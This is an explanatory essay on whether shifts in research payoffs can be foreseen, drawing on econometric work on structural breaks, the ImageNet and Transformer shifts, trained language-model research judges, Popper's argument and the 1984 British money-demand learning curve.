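# Whether Shifts in Research Payoffs Can Be Foreseen

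## Research payoffs, structural breaks and what counts as foresight

A research payoff is what a unit of effort in a research direction yields, such as a gain in performance on a standard test or a result that others can build on. Payoffs differ between directions and change over time, sometimes within a year or two. Anyone who ranks directions by expected payoff before the work starts, such as a funder, a laboratory head or a student choosing a thesis topic, acts as a research judge. Since 2025, several groups have also trained language models to do this. Human and model judges may be able to foresee a change in payoffs, or they may only notice it afterwards. This is a forecasting question, and economists have an older literature on it. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, quote colleagues who warned in October 1941 that the economic relations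 of 1935–39 might no longer exist.

Machine learning, the field that builds programs which learn from examples, has gone through two well-known shifts of this sort. Until 2011, the best programs in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, relied on hand-designed image features. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%, the share of test photographs for which all five of its allowed guesses were wrong. In 2012 a deep network, a many-layered model that learns its own features from the pixels, won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks.

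Before 2017, language processing usually relied on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, sometimes with the help of attention, a mechanism that lets the model look back at particular earlier words. In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, which keeps attention and drops the recurrence. In the topic counts of *BERTrend* (2024), attention grows from a weak signal into a very large trend after that month.

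### A judge trained on the past

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would perform better. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, each pair aimed at the same goal, and labelled each pair with the idea that had won on more benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). They trained the model on 6,000 of these pairs to pick the winner from written descriptions alone. With a tool for looking up older papers, the trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, while the untrained model did no better than chance. On 45 harder pairs, the trained model was right 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. That difference is only seven pairs, so the comparison with people is suggestive at best.

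This procedure does not reward the model for expecting change. Every label comes from a finished experiment, and training makes those labels more probable, so the model becomes a compressed record of which kinds of idea have won. Although it does not store a fixed number for each direction, its predictions depend on the link between an idea's description and its result staying the same. Castle and colleagues find the same premise in the traditional theory of economic forecasting, which assumes that the forecasting model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure will hardly change over the forecast period.

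How much we can learn about this premise from a good score depends on the dates of the test items. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards and reached 77.1%. On each leaderboard they grouped the ideas by year of publication and put about 80% of each group in the training set and 20% in the test set. No idea appears in both sets, but both cover the same years, so a payoff that shifted in 2018 would have shifted in both. (They also report that the skill carries over to 705 pairs from other fields, built from papers published in 2024 or later.) Wen and colleagues used a stricter test. Every test pair contains at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and the look-up tool could fetch only papers from before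 that date.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges on papers published through 2024 and tested them on pairs of papers from 2025. Their best judge scored 83.1% on the 2025 pairs and 82.7% on the main test, so its accuracy did not fall on the later papers. The largest judge, trained from an older base model, fell from 81.5% on the main test to 73.9% on the 2025 pairs, which may be a sign that it was becoming outdated. The best judge's result is evidence against the idea that a trained judge must become outdated immediately. It is weak evidence about sudden shifts, because a judge that relies on past patterns does well in any year when those patterns continue, and neither group chose a test period that spanned a change like the one in 2012.

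When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge stops in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which may be another sign of ageing. They suspect that weaker reasoning and older knowledge both contributed, but their experiment could not separate the two effects.

### When the average moves

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, after which a model fitted to the past misleads. Not every break does the same damage. Castle and colleagues show this with an equation that, cut down to a single influence, reads

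y(t) = θ + β · (z(t−1) − κ) + ε(t)

For research, let y be the payoff of a project and θ the average payoff of its direction. The influence z might be the amount of data a team can get, κ is the average of z, β is the strength of its effect, and ε is noise.

If nothing changes and the judge simply does not know about z, its forecasts are less exact but right on average, because z − κ averages out to zero. If β and κ both change while θ stays the same, the forecasts scatter more widely but are still right on average. But if θ moves to a new value θ*, the forecasts miss by θ* − θ on average until the judge changes its estimate of θ, even if it had the equation exactly right beforehand. Such a change in the average level of a variable is called a location shift. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) calls unmodelled location shifts the most pernicious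 source of systematic forecast failure.

The forecast origin and the lead time both matter for any claim to have foreseen such a shift. The forecast origin is the date on which the judge makes the forecast, and the judge may use only information available by then. In the test by Wen and colleagues, it is 1 June 2024. The lead time is the interval between a warning and the shift it warns of.

### From 10 to 4

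In this example, a research direction yields 10 units per project in periods 1 to 4 and 4 units from period 5 on, with no noise. The table gives the forecast error (payoff minus forecast) for four judges.

| | Periods 1–4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Period 7 | Period 8 | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Never learns | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 24 |
| Averages all past results | 0 | −6 | −4.8 | −4 | −3.4 | 18.2 |
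| Copies the last result | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Warned before period 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation describes a judge that never updates, so its error keeps the same sign and size indefinitely. A judge that expects each result to match the last one makes that error only once, in the first period after the shift. A judge that averages all past results adjusts slowly, because results from before the shift outnumber those from after it for a long time. Retraining a model on an ever larger archive has roughly the same effect.

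Forecast errors matter only when they affect a choice, so suppose a rival direction pays a steady 7. From period 5 on, each project in the old direction pays 3 units less than the rival. The warned judge switches in time and loses nothing. The judge that copies the last result loses 3 units once, and the one that never learns loses 3 in every period. The averaging judge does as badly as the one that never learns for several periods, because its forecast for the old direction falls to 7 in period 9 and below 7 only in period 10.

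Copying the last result is the simplest example of a robust forecasting device, a correction that puts a forecast back on track after a break without explaining the break. Castle and colleagues compare such devices to insurance, and their drawback is extra forecast error when results are noisy. If payoffs scatter around a steady average with variance σ², a judge that knows the average has an error variance of σ². One that copies the last result has an error variance of 2σ², because its error includes the noise of both the previous project and the next.

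The device also needs results to copy. If the example is reversed, so that the direction's payoff rises from 4 to 10 while the rival's stays at 7, every judge without a warning sends all projects to the rival. Nobody works in the improved direction, so no result arrives to correct the forecast. People already working in a direction can discover that its payoff has fallen, but a rise in a direction nobody works in is discovered only if someone ignores the ranking and tries it. The ImageNet contest looked similar. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) notes that no team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011 and that exactly one did in 2012. Before the 2012 results, a judge who learned only from the contest's own past results had no data on deep networks.

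### Foresight, nowcasting and detection

Foresight means recognizing a break before it happens, nowcasting while it happens, and detection after it has happened. In the table, only the warned judge has foresight. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry list six conditions for foresight, the first of which is that the break is predictable at all, and they add that the lead time may be too short to be useful. The lead time needed depends on how long a project takes. If projects take two periods, a warning one period before the shift comes too late for everyone who has just started.

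Nowcasting has time to work because shifts are seldom instantaneous. The step from 10 to 4 is a simplification. Castle and colleagues expect location shifts to appear in real data as smoother curves, since systems take time to adjust. During that time, economists estimate a total from its parts, and Castle and Hendry (2010), in *Nowcasting from disaggregates in the face of location shifts*, study how to do this when the averages are moving. Researchers could similarly watch contest results and preprints (papers posted before peer review) while journals and citation counts lag behind.

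Forecasters can detect a break from their own errors. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry look for a run of forecast errors that all have the same sign and keep growing as the forecast origin advances. A single error proves little. If errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, three in a row will share a sign by chance one time in four, and five in a row one time in sixteen, so a careful forecaster has to wait before concluding that a break has occurred.

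Feedback in research is slow. A project commonly takes months, publication takes more months, and citations build up over years. If each result reaches the judge that copies the last result two periods later than before, the judge misses by 6 in periods 5, 6 and 7, three times the original damage, with no change in its method. The delay is worst for judges that learn from citations. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so in practice they use the count so far. They acknowledge that some papers draw few citations at first and become highly influential later. Work that opens a new direction could plausibly follow this pattern.

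### Payoff and popularity

Another difficulty with citations is that they partly measure how many people work on a topic. A topic's popularity, meaning the number of papers or researchers it attracts, can shift as abruptly as its payoff and is much easier to count. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics across publication venues and found that many stay marginal for several years and then surge within one to three years. Large language models and diffusion models (used mostly to generate images) rose this way, while reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward, grew smoothly. These counts show where researchers went but not what a project in each topic yielded, and the same is true of the rise of attention in *BERTrend*.

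A method's payoff and its popularity need not shift at the same time. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, before the ImageNet result of 30 September 2012, and that the field at large did not follow until after ImageNet. Someone who took those wins seriously would have had more than a year's notice of the change in popularity. The change in payoff, though, had already happened by then, at least for the kind of task in those contests. It was fair to ask at the time whether the wins would carry over to a much larger problem. The 2010 ImageNet set had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 classes, against 19,737 images in 20 classes for PASCAL VOC, then the better established contest.

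A method's popularity also affects its payoff. As deep learning spread, Google and Facebook released free software (TensorFlow and PyTorch) that made such models far easier to build, so the same effort produced more. Dotan and Milli argue that the field also came to judge methods mainly where data and computing power are plentiful. Deep networks do best there, while other methods can often do better on small data sets. If they are right, some apparent shifts in payoff are changes in what people agree to measure. That would not explain the 2012 drop in error from 25.8% to 16.4%, which came in the same contest under the same error measure. Because a payoff depends on how it is measured, a forecast has to specify the measure.

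Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues train judges to predict which idea will score higher on a benchmark, which is a question about payoff. Tong and colleagues train theirs to predict which paper will collect more citations. They compare only papers from the same field and period, which removes the crudest effects of fashion, but within a field a paper on a growing topic still has more potential citers. One printed sample of the judge's reasoning includes "citation momentum" among the grounds for its correct answer. A judge trained this way may learn to predict which topics will attract researchers without learning to predict research payoffs.

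### Counting hits and false alarms

A judge who warns often will sometimes be right, so a score has to include the misses and the false alarms. Suppose that payoffs shift in 10 of 200 directions over some years, and that a judge issues 20 warnings, 8 of them correct. The base rate is the share of all cases, warned or not, in which the event occurs, which is 10 in 200, or 5%. Precision is the share of warnings that prove right, which is 8 in 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of events that the judge warned of, which is 8 in 10, or 80%.

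Accuracy is a misleading measure when the event is rare. A judge who never warns is right about 190 of 200 directions, or 95%, but has a recall of zero. Recall alone is also misleading, because a judge who warns about everything reaches 100%. The ImageNet organizers had seen this problem in an older object detection contest, where programs reached high recall at very low precision by returning many doubtful detections.

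Precision also depends on the base rate, even if the judge's skill stays the same. The judge above raised 12 false alarms among 190 stable directions, about 6%. If the same judge assessed 1,000 directions of which only 10 shift, a base rate of 1%, it would still catch 8 of the shifts, but it would also raise about 63 false alarms among the 990 stable directions. Its precision would fall from 40% to about 11%. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of its sample, and a sample chosen to include many famous shifts will make any warning sign look more precise than it would be in practice. The accuracy figures for the trained judges measure how often the judge picked the better or more cited idea from a pair, and a judge could score 77% on that task without ever having warned of a shift.

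## What must be true for a break to be forecast

To warn of a shift, a judge needs some knowledge of its causes before it happens. In their 2011 chapter on forecasting breaks, Castle and colleagues turn this requirement into six necessary conditions:

1. The break is predictable, which means that its causes precede it.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information at the forecast origin.
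4. The forecasting model uses the information.
5. The forecaster has a workable method for choosing the right model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and the forecaster knows how uncertain they are.

Failing any one of these is enough to miss the break. That leaves nowcasting or a robust device.

### A wave and a banking crisis

Castle and colleagues first apply the conditions to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, because people disagree less about its causes than about those of economic events. Tension at a subduction zone, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, triggered an undersea earthquake off Sumatra, which caused the wave. So the causes preceded the event. Geologists also know that an earthquake lowers the stress in the part of a fault that ruptures and raises it elsewhere, which makes later earthquakes somewhat predictable, though their timing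 remains very uncertain. The chapter cites a 1997 paper by Stein, Barka and Dieterich for predictions of the 1999 earthquake in İzmit, Turkey.

Nobody could have forecast the Sumatra earthquake with the measurements available at the time, although researchers showed two years later that the stress in the region had been measurable. The tsunami that followed was missed for lack of equipment. Instruments that can detect a tsunami and warn distant coasts already existed in the Pacific, but the Indian Ocean only got them later. With data from these instruments, forecasters can use physical theory to choose a model that predicts the time and place of impact to within fairly small margins. A few centuries ago, nobody would have known which model to choose.

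The financial crisis of 2007–2009 meets the conditions much less well. Some causes were in place beforehand, including home loans to borrowers with weak credit, banks with little capital, and lenders who took risks because others would bear the losses. Other causes were decisions that officials had not yet made. Officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, although JPMorgan had earlier absorbed its rival Bear Stearns, and governments later rescued many of the largest financial institutions. Some relevant information was public, but the scale of the loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only later. Economists also disagree about how to build and choose a model for such an event. Castle and colleagues conclude that forecasts of whether an economic break will happen, when, in which direction and how large it will be have very wide margins of error, and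 that no reliable measure of their accuracy exists.

People also react to forecasts. If a trusted forecaster had predicted the crisis, governments and banks would have tried to prevent it, and if they had succeeded the forecast would have looked wrong. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the car's brakes repaired, soon afterwards makes a successful emergency stop, and does not complain to the garage that the accident never happened. The point is fair, but a bad forecaster can use the same excuse, because an averted crisis and a false alarm can look alike afterwards. The excuse matters less for rising research payoffs, because a credible forecast that a direction's payoff is about to rise would attract people to it and make the rise more likely to show up.

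### The conditions applied to ImageNet

The chapter does not cover machine learning, but the ImageNet result of 30 September 2012 is a reasonable test case. Suppose that on 1 January 2012, nine months earlier, the judge wants to forecast whether deep networks are about to displace hand-designed image features.

The causes were mostly in place, since deep networks and the large set of labelled photographs already existed. Relevant information also existed, and some of it was available, because Schmidhuber's team had won its first contest in May 2011. If the forecast origin were one year earlier, the judge would not have that result and would have much less evidence to use.

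The next step depends on which contests the judge followed. A judge who knew only the ImageNet contest's own results had no data on deep networks. A judge who followed other contests did, but still needed a way to decide whether methods that win on small image collections also win on large ones or fall behind as the number of categories grows. The ImageNet contest had run only twice, with hand-designed features winning both times, so its record could not settle this. Deciding that question seems to have been the weakest step in the forecast.

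A useful forecast would also have needed to estimate the size of the gain. The deep network finished 9.8 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. A team that had spent years on hand-designed features would have decided differently about a one-point gain than about a ten-point one.

All of this benefits from hindsight. It starts from a method that succeeded, looks backwards for signs, and leaves out any methods that won a small contest in 2011 and then had no further success. A judge in January 2012 would have had to tell the method that would succeed from any that would not.

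### Unpredictable to whom

The judge who watched only ImageNet and the judge who watched other contests had different information about the same event. Castle and colleagues illustrate such a difference with James Cook's arrival in New Zealand in October 1769. A Māori looking out to sea on 6 October could not have predicted the break that Cook's arrival brought, and had no words for many of the things on his ship, such as cannons. Cook was looking for land, so finding it was not a complete surprise to him. An observer on the Moon with the right telescope could have followed the ship and predicted the meeting.

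The observer on the Moon would still need to meet all six conditions. Clouds would hide the ship from an optical telescope, strong winds could blow it off course, and a hidden rock could wreck it after the forecast. Castle and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish in advance whether a particular break will be predictable, because that depends on what information exists. The claim that nobody could have foreseen a shift is therefore hard to check, because it covers everybody's information. It is easier to check whether a particular judge, with particular sources, could have foreseen it.

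### Three kinds of unpredictability

Even a forecaster with excellent sources will sometimes be surprised, and not every surprise is a break. *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability.

A variable ε is *intrinsically* unpredictable if the available information I makes no difference to the probabilities of its outcomes:

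D(ε(t) | I(t−1)) = D(ε(t))

Here D is the probability distribution, and the bar means "given". The roll of a fair die is an example. In machine learning, part of the difference between two training runs that differ only in their random starting points is probably another. In such cases, a forecaster can do no better than state the spread of outcomes.

*Instance* unpredictability arises when extreme outcomes have a small probability and nobody knows when one will occur or how large it will be. The distribution can be known and constant. Hendry and Mizon call such an outcome a "Black Swan," Nassim Taleb's term. A research direction in which most projects yield little and one in a hundred yields a great deal would be unpredictable in this way even if nothing about it changed.

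*Extrinsic* unpredictability arises when the distribution D itself changes between time t and time t+1 in a way nobody anticipated. The probabilities a forecaster worked out beforehand are then wrong. An unforeseen location shift is one example.

An extreme draw and a location shift can look identical at first, but they differ in what follows. By Chebyshev's inequality, an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most 1 in 100, whatever the shape of the distribution. Two in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 if the draws are independent. After a location shift, outcomes far from the old average keep coming, because they are ordinary outcomes around the new one. Hendry and Mizon give the example of the average age at death, which has risen from about 40 to about 80 since the Middle Ages, so a death at 80 today is an ordinary outcome rather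 than an extreme draw from the medieval distribution.

The distinction between an extreme draw and a shift also depends on which variable is being followed. Hendry and Mizon note that an extreme draw in a rate of change permanently shifts the level unless something reverses it. Suppose a benchmark record usually improves by one point a year, then improves by ten points in a single year. If later work builds on that result, the level of performance has shifted permanently. If the yearly gain then returns to one point, a judge of research payoffs should treat the ten points as an extreme draw, but if the gains stay large, the payoff has shifted too.

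### Regular forces and break drivers

Castle and colleagues divide what a forecaster might know into two sets, because different kinds of information help with different kinds of surprise. Set J contains the regular forces that explain ordinary variation. For the amount of money people hold, these are incomes, prices and interest rates. Set K contains the break drivers, which may come from politics, law, technology, geology or war. One example is the 1984 Act that let British banks pay interest on current accounts. The two sets can have little in common. The forces that start a civil war, for example, may be very different from those that keep it going. For a research direction, J might include its past results and the budgets of its teams, and K might include a new data set or a new type of chip. Castle and colleagues admit that the border between the sets may not be clear in practice.

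With T as the forecast origin, the expected outcome in the next period is

E[y(T+1) | J(T), K(T+1)] = h₀(J(T)) + h₁(K(T+1))

The function h₀ stays constant over time. The term h₁ is usually zero and takes another value only when a break driver acts. In the earlier example, where a direction's payoff falls from 10 to 4, h₀ is 10 throughout, and h₁ is 0 in periods 1 to 4 and −6 from period 5 on.

The formula requires K at time T+1, which nobody has in advance. The best a forecaster can do is use K at a slightly earlier time, T+1−δ, where δ is a fraction of a period, and replace h₁ with its expected value given that information. If the latest news implies a 50% chance that the break driver will act, the forecast is 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 7. If the news contains no information about the driver, the expected shift is zero and the forecast stays at 10, the value based on J alone.

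The forecast of 7 is the correct average of the two possible payoffs, 10 and 4, but it is certain to be wrong by 3. A judge who reports only the average leaves out the spread between the payoffs, which matters most to someone choosing a project. This is one reason Castle and colleagues require a measure of uncertainty along with the forecast.

Since δ is less than one, K gives less than one period's notice in this set-up. If the period is a quarter, that is less than three months, which is too short for most research projects. The forecaster also has to know how K changes the outcome, and a new kind of break driver has no history from which to estimate h₁. Castle and colleagues mention a terrorist attack as a one-off event for which a forecaster may have to adjust the forecast by hand. The first very large labelled image collection would have posed the same problem.

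There is also a set M of relevant information that nobody knows is relevant. Forecasts that miss the part of K or M that explains a shift are wrong on average. This is consistent with the theorem Hendry and Mizon prove, that forecasts made with less information are still right on average, because they point out that the proof averages over the distribution in force when the forecaster makes the forecast. After a shift, the outcomes come from a different distribution. If a trained research judge's stated probabilities match the results on last year's papers, it is right on average for last year's distribution, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be right on average for next year's.

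### Breaks out need breaks in

If a judge tries to avoid K by watching an ordinary variable x that explains the payoff y, then x must itself have had a location shift to explain one in y. Castle and colleagues express this with a phrase adapted from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright: "breaks out" need "breaks in". To forecast the shift in y, the judge must have predicted the earlier shift in x, or that shift must have happened long enough ago to leave time for a forecast.

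To forecast a shift, a forecaster must know its cause and also be able to predict that cause or see it happen first. Hendry and Mizon give the example of oil prices, which have an important effect on inflation and often improve models of past inflation. Oil prices do little to improve forecasts, because changes in them are at least as hard to predict as changes in inflation. If the arrival of large data sets explains the 2012 shift, a forecaster had a better chance, because the data arrived first. The useful lead time is then the delay between the arrival of the data and the shift in payoffs.

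The chapter illustrates an exception with a bank that has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 95. If its assets lose a little over 5% of their value, which need not be a much larger fall than usual, the bank becomes insolvent and closes. An ordinary move in its assets changes the bank's situation abruptly because their value crosses a threshold. Lehman Brothers may have been such a case, as a fall of around 5% was enough.

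Research could contain thresholds of this kind. If one method improves steadily as data accumulate and its rival does not, the better choice changes when the first overtakes the second, even without a break in the supply of data. Someone who knew both performance trends could forecast the date. In the bank's case, the forecaster knows the threshold from accounting rules. Without such a rule, Castle and colleagues say, a forecaster needs at least one past shift to locate the threshold, and the relation must then stay constant until the next shift.

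### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The theory so far treats foresight as difficult, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that foresight about new knowledge is impossible. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks theories that claim to know where history must lead. The blogger naimisha_forest sets out the argument from its preface in *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, that no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for such predictions, and that historicism therefore fails.

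The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper's short defence of it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger's example is the internet. If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that his short defence was not a proof, but said he had a separate proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

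Some readers took the argument to cover every forecast that depends on discovery. Routledge quotes Samuel Brittan's 2005 comment that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". On that reading, ranking research directions by expected payoff would be pointless, because that payoff is largely new knowledge.

Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his distinction between a conditional prediction, "if X takes place, then Y will take place", and a prophecy, "Y will take place". Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and Popper thought that human society is none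 of these.

Popper also warned against confusing a trend with a law, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. By his standards, a forecaster in 2012 should not have predicted that deep networks would win at ImageNet just from their wins elsewhere, but could legitimately have predicted that they would win if trained on enough labelled images, given a testable theory of why more images help them.

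An opinion column, Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, gives several replies to the stronger reading. One is that people can foresee roughly what is coming without knowing the details, as some did with television at the beginning of the twentieth century. The columnist prefers another, that Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what we do not know now, then we do not know any of it now. The columnist compares this to a professor who tells students they will get some exam questions wrong because they cannot know answers they do not know. This reasoning does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The columnist still expects many unanticipated discoveries, and denies only that logic can prove there will be any.

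Popper's argument is strong against forecasting the content of a discovery, since anyone who could have written down the Transformer's design in 2016 would have invented it. A research judge forecasting whether a direction will be fruitful needs only a probability, which can be useful without knowing the result. The judge that Wen and colleagues trained is evidence for this, since it did much better than chance.

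However, the judge did not have to come up with the ideas, because others had already described them. A judge cannot rank a direction that nobody has thought of. In 2016 a judge could have expected attention to become more important, since many language programs already used it, but could not have listed the Transformer. Broad forecasts escape Popper's objection more easily than narrow ones, but they are less useful. For example, a correct forecast of television made in 1900 would not have shown an investor which workshop to fund.

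Popper's separate proof concerns predictors that forecast their own results, so it would apply to a whole field that tried to forecast itself, but it does not obviously apply to a judge who forecasts other people's experiments. Hendry and Mizon conclude from "breaks out need breaks in" that logic alone does not rule out foreseeing some shifts, however hard forecasters may find it. The two positions are compatible where something other than new knowledge causes the break, such as a law with a starting date or a machine that a factory has already begun to build.

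### The missing example

Castle and colleagues say they have "no positive and clear-cut economic examples" of a break that someone forecast before it occurred. Their closest example is a repeated break, in which economists used a learning curve estimated from American data to forecast how British savers would adjust to a similar change. The economists forecast only the course of the adjustment, after the change had already happened. The chapter concludes that it remains unknown whether breaks can be predicted from the information available when the forecast is made.

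They still think the attempt is worthwhile, and they point to volcanoes. People once left eruption forecasting to fortune-tellers. Fifty years of sustained research and data collection have made the forecasts much better, although volcanologists still give probabilities instead of exact predictions. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because volcanoes do not react to forecasts and their physics does not change while people study it.

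Hendry and Mizon did not offer an example in 2014 either. They doubt that anyone could write down, once and for all, a probability distribution that covers every future break. They think the best prospect for avoiding repeated forecast errors is to work out, after a break, how long it is likely to last.

The trained research judges do not provide a convincing example, since they were not tested on naming a research direction whose payoff was about to shift. A convincing example would be a dated forecast that named the driver of the break and gave the size and timing of the shift. It would also need a record of the forecaster's other warnings, because a single success may be luck.

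## Changes announced in advance: laws and policies

A law usually has a published starting date, so a forecaster who follows politics can often see this kind of break driver well before it takes effect. But the forecaster can't work out from the date how large the shift will be or how quickly it will happen. Economists have studied several times a 1984 change in British law that altered how much money people kept in their current accounts.

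### Interest on British current accounts

M1 is a measure of money that counts cash and bank deposits that people can withdraw on demand. People hold more of it when their incomes rise and less when its opportunity cost rises. The opportunity cost is the interest they give up by not putting the money elsewhere. In September 1983 The Spectator (1983) noted that banks paid no interest on current accounts, so the opportunity cost of money in those accounts was the whole market rate.

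According to *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008), the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts and required them to report interest payments to the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority. If the market rate is 10% and a current account starts to pay 6%, the opportunity cost of keeping money in the account falls from 10% to 4%. The reporting rule gave savers who had never paid tax on interest from other deposits a further reason to switch to a current account. They could keep earning interest and, if asked why they had declared none before, answer that current accounts had not paid any.

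The law's name and content are less certain than this account suggests. In their later paper on breaks in trend, Castle and colleagues attribute the same break to a Finance Act in the third quarter of 1984. vLex's *Finance Act 1984* (1984) dates the Act to 26 July, which fits. But section 27 taxes bank interest rather than legalizing it, by making banks pay income tax on their depositors' interest at a single "composite rate". Such a tax would make little sense unless banks already paid interest on some accounts. Treasury officials say in papers from around the 1984 Budget, held in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive, that M1 had become an unsatisfactory measure, largely because interest-bearing wholesale deposits were growing fast. It seems safer to say that the tax treatment changed and that interest on ordinary current accounts spread at about the same time.

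The effect on forecasts is clearer. A model estimated on data from before the change kept predicting that money, income and interest rates would return to their old relation, so its forecasts of M1 were persistently too low.

### The learning curve

Savers did not all hear about the new accounts at once. In their 2008 paper, Castle and colleagues therefore multiply the interest rate on current accounts by a weight that rises gradually from near 0 to 1:

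w(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[α − β(t − t* + 1)]) from quarter t* on, and 0 before

Here t* is the third quarter of 1984, α sets how late the adjustment starts, and β sets how fast it runs. The opportunity cost is the market rate minus w times the current-account rate. If the market rate is 10%, the current-account rate is 6% and w is 0.5, the opportunity cost is 7%. Fitting the curve to data up to mid-1989 gives α = 3.16 and β = 0.74, which means that savers had made about 63% of the adjustment after four quarters and 97% after eight.

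Hendry and Ericsson (1990), in *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money in the United Kingdom and the United States*, had already modelled the British adjustment with a curve of this kind. They could take the curve from the United States because a similar change had happened there first. Interest-bearing current accounts became available nationwide there in 1981, and a second type followed in 1983. Baba, Hendry and Starr (1992), in *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A., 1960-1988*, used the curve for these accounts and for new savings products. They reasoned that savers need time to hear about a new product and trust it, and that they learn faster when it pays much more than the old ones.

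### A known date and an unknown size

A forecaster in 1984 could not have estimated the curve from British data, because savers had only just begun to react. In their 2011 chapter, Castle and colleagues work out what this costs in a simplified case. From period T on, the variable follows

y(t) = μ + λ · [1 − exp(−ψ(t − T + 1))] + ε(t)

where μ is the old average, λ is the eventual size of the shift, ψ is its speed and ε is noise with variance σ². The forecaster knows the form of the equation and the date T, but not λ or ψ. After seeing the result for period T, the forecaster has to forecast period T+1.

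They compare three methods. One estimates the equation from the data. The other two are robust devices: copying the last result, and intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. All three have the same mean squared error:

λ² · exp(−2ψ) · [1 − exp(−ψ)]² + 2σ²

With a shift of size 10, a speed of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the average rises by 3.9 in period T and is 6.3 above its old level in period T+1. All three methods forecast no further rise after period T, so they miss by 2.4 on average. Their mean squared error is about 7.7, of which 5.7 comes from squaring that miss and 2 from noise. A forecaster who ignores the break misses by 6.3 on average and has a mean squared error of about 41 if the old average is estimated from a long history.

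After only one result, even someone who knows the true equation cannot determine both the size and the speed of a shift. A rise of 3.9 could come from a shift of 10 at a speed of 0.5, a shift of 20 at a speed of about 0.22, or a shift of 3.9 that is already complete.

With a second result, the forecaster can estimate both unknowns, but only roughly. Copying the last result now has a mean squared error of about 4.1. Intercept correction does worse, at about 8.5, if it averages the last two errors, because the older error dates from when the shift had barely started. The estimated equation's mean squared error has no simple formula. In 10,000 simulated runs with a smaller and slower shift, Castle and colleagues found that the equation beat intercept correction but was only about as accurate as copying the last result, even four periods after the break.

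The learning curve worked better on the British data. The first possible estimates, in the first quarter of 1985, were α = 85.8 and β = 28.9, which implied that savers would go from no adjustment to full adjustment in about two quarters. The estimates were plausible one quarter later, and using them cut the typical forecast error by 55%. Intercept correction was still more accurate at first, but the learning curve was more accurate after three quarters. Modelling the break was reasonably useful, though the benefit came about a year after the law.

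### Why a borrowed curve can help

In the simplified case, a forecaster can also gain from another country's experience by taking the speed of 0.5 from an earlier shift there. The first rise of 3.9 then determines the size of the new shift, and the forecast for the next period is 3.9 × 1.61, or 6.3, which is right on average. The mean squared error is 1 + 1.61², about 3.6, less than half of 7.7. The borrowed speed need not be exact, since the error is about 3.8 if it is twice the true speed and about 4.6 if it is half.

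The real British case depends on which American curve the forecaster borrows. The 2011 chapter describes the curve as estimated by Baba and colleagues for the United States, but they write in their 1992 article that they chose a "plausible if ad hoc" curve, with α = 7 and β = 0.8, and assumed that 20 quarters were enough for full adjustment. The 2008 paper gives the values 5.0 and 1.2 and attributes them to Hendry and Ericsson's work with American data. The table shows the weights each pair implies.

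| Quarters after the start | British data (3.16, 0.74) | Hendry and Ericsson (5.0, 1.2) | Baba and colleagues (7, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
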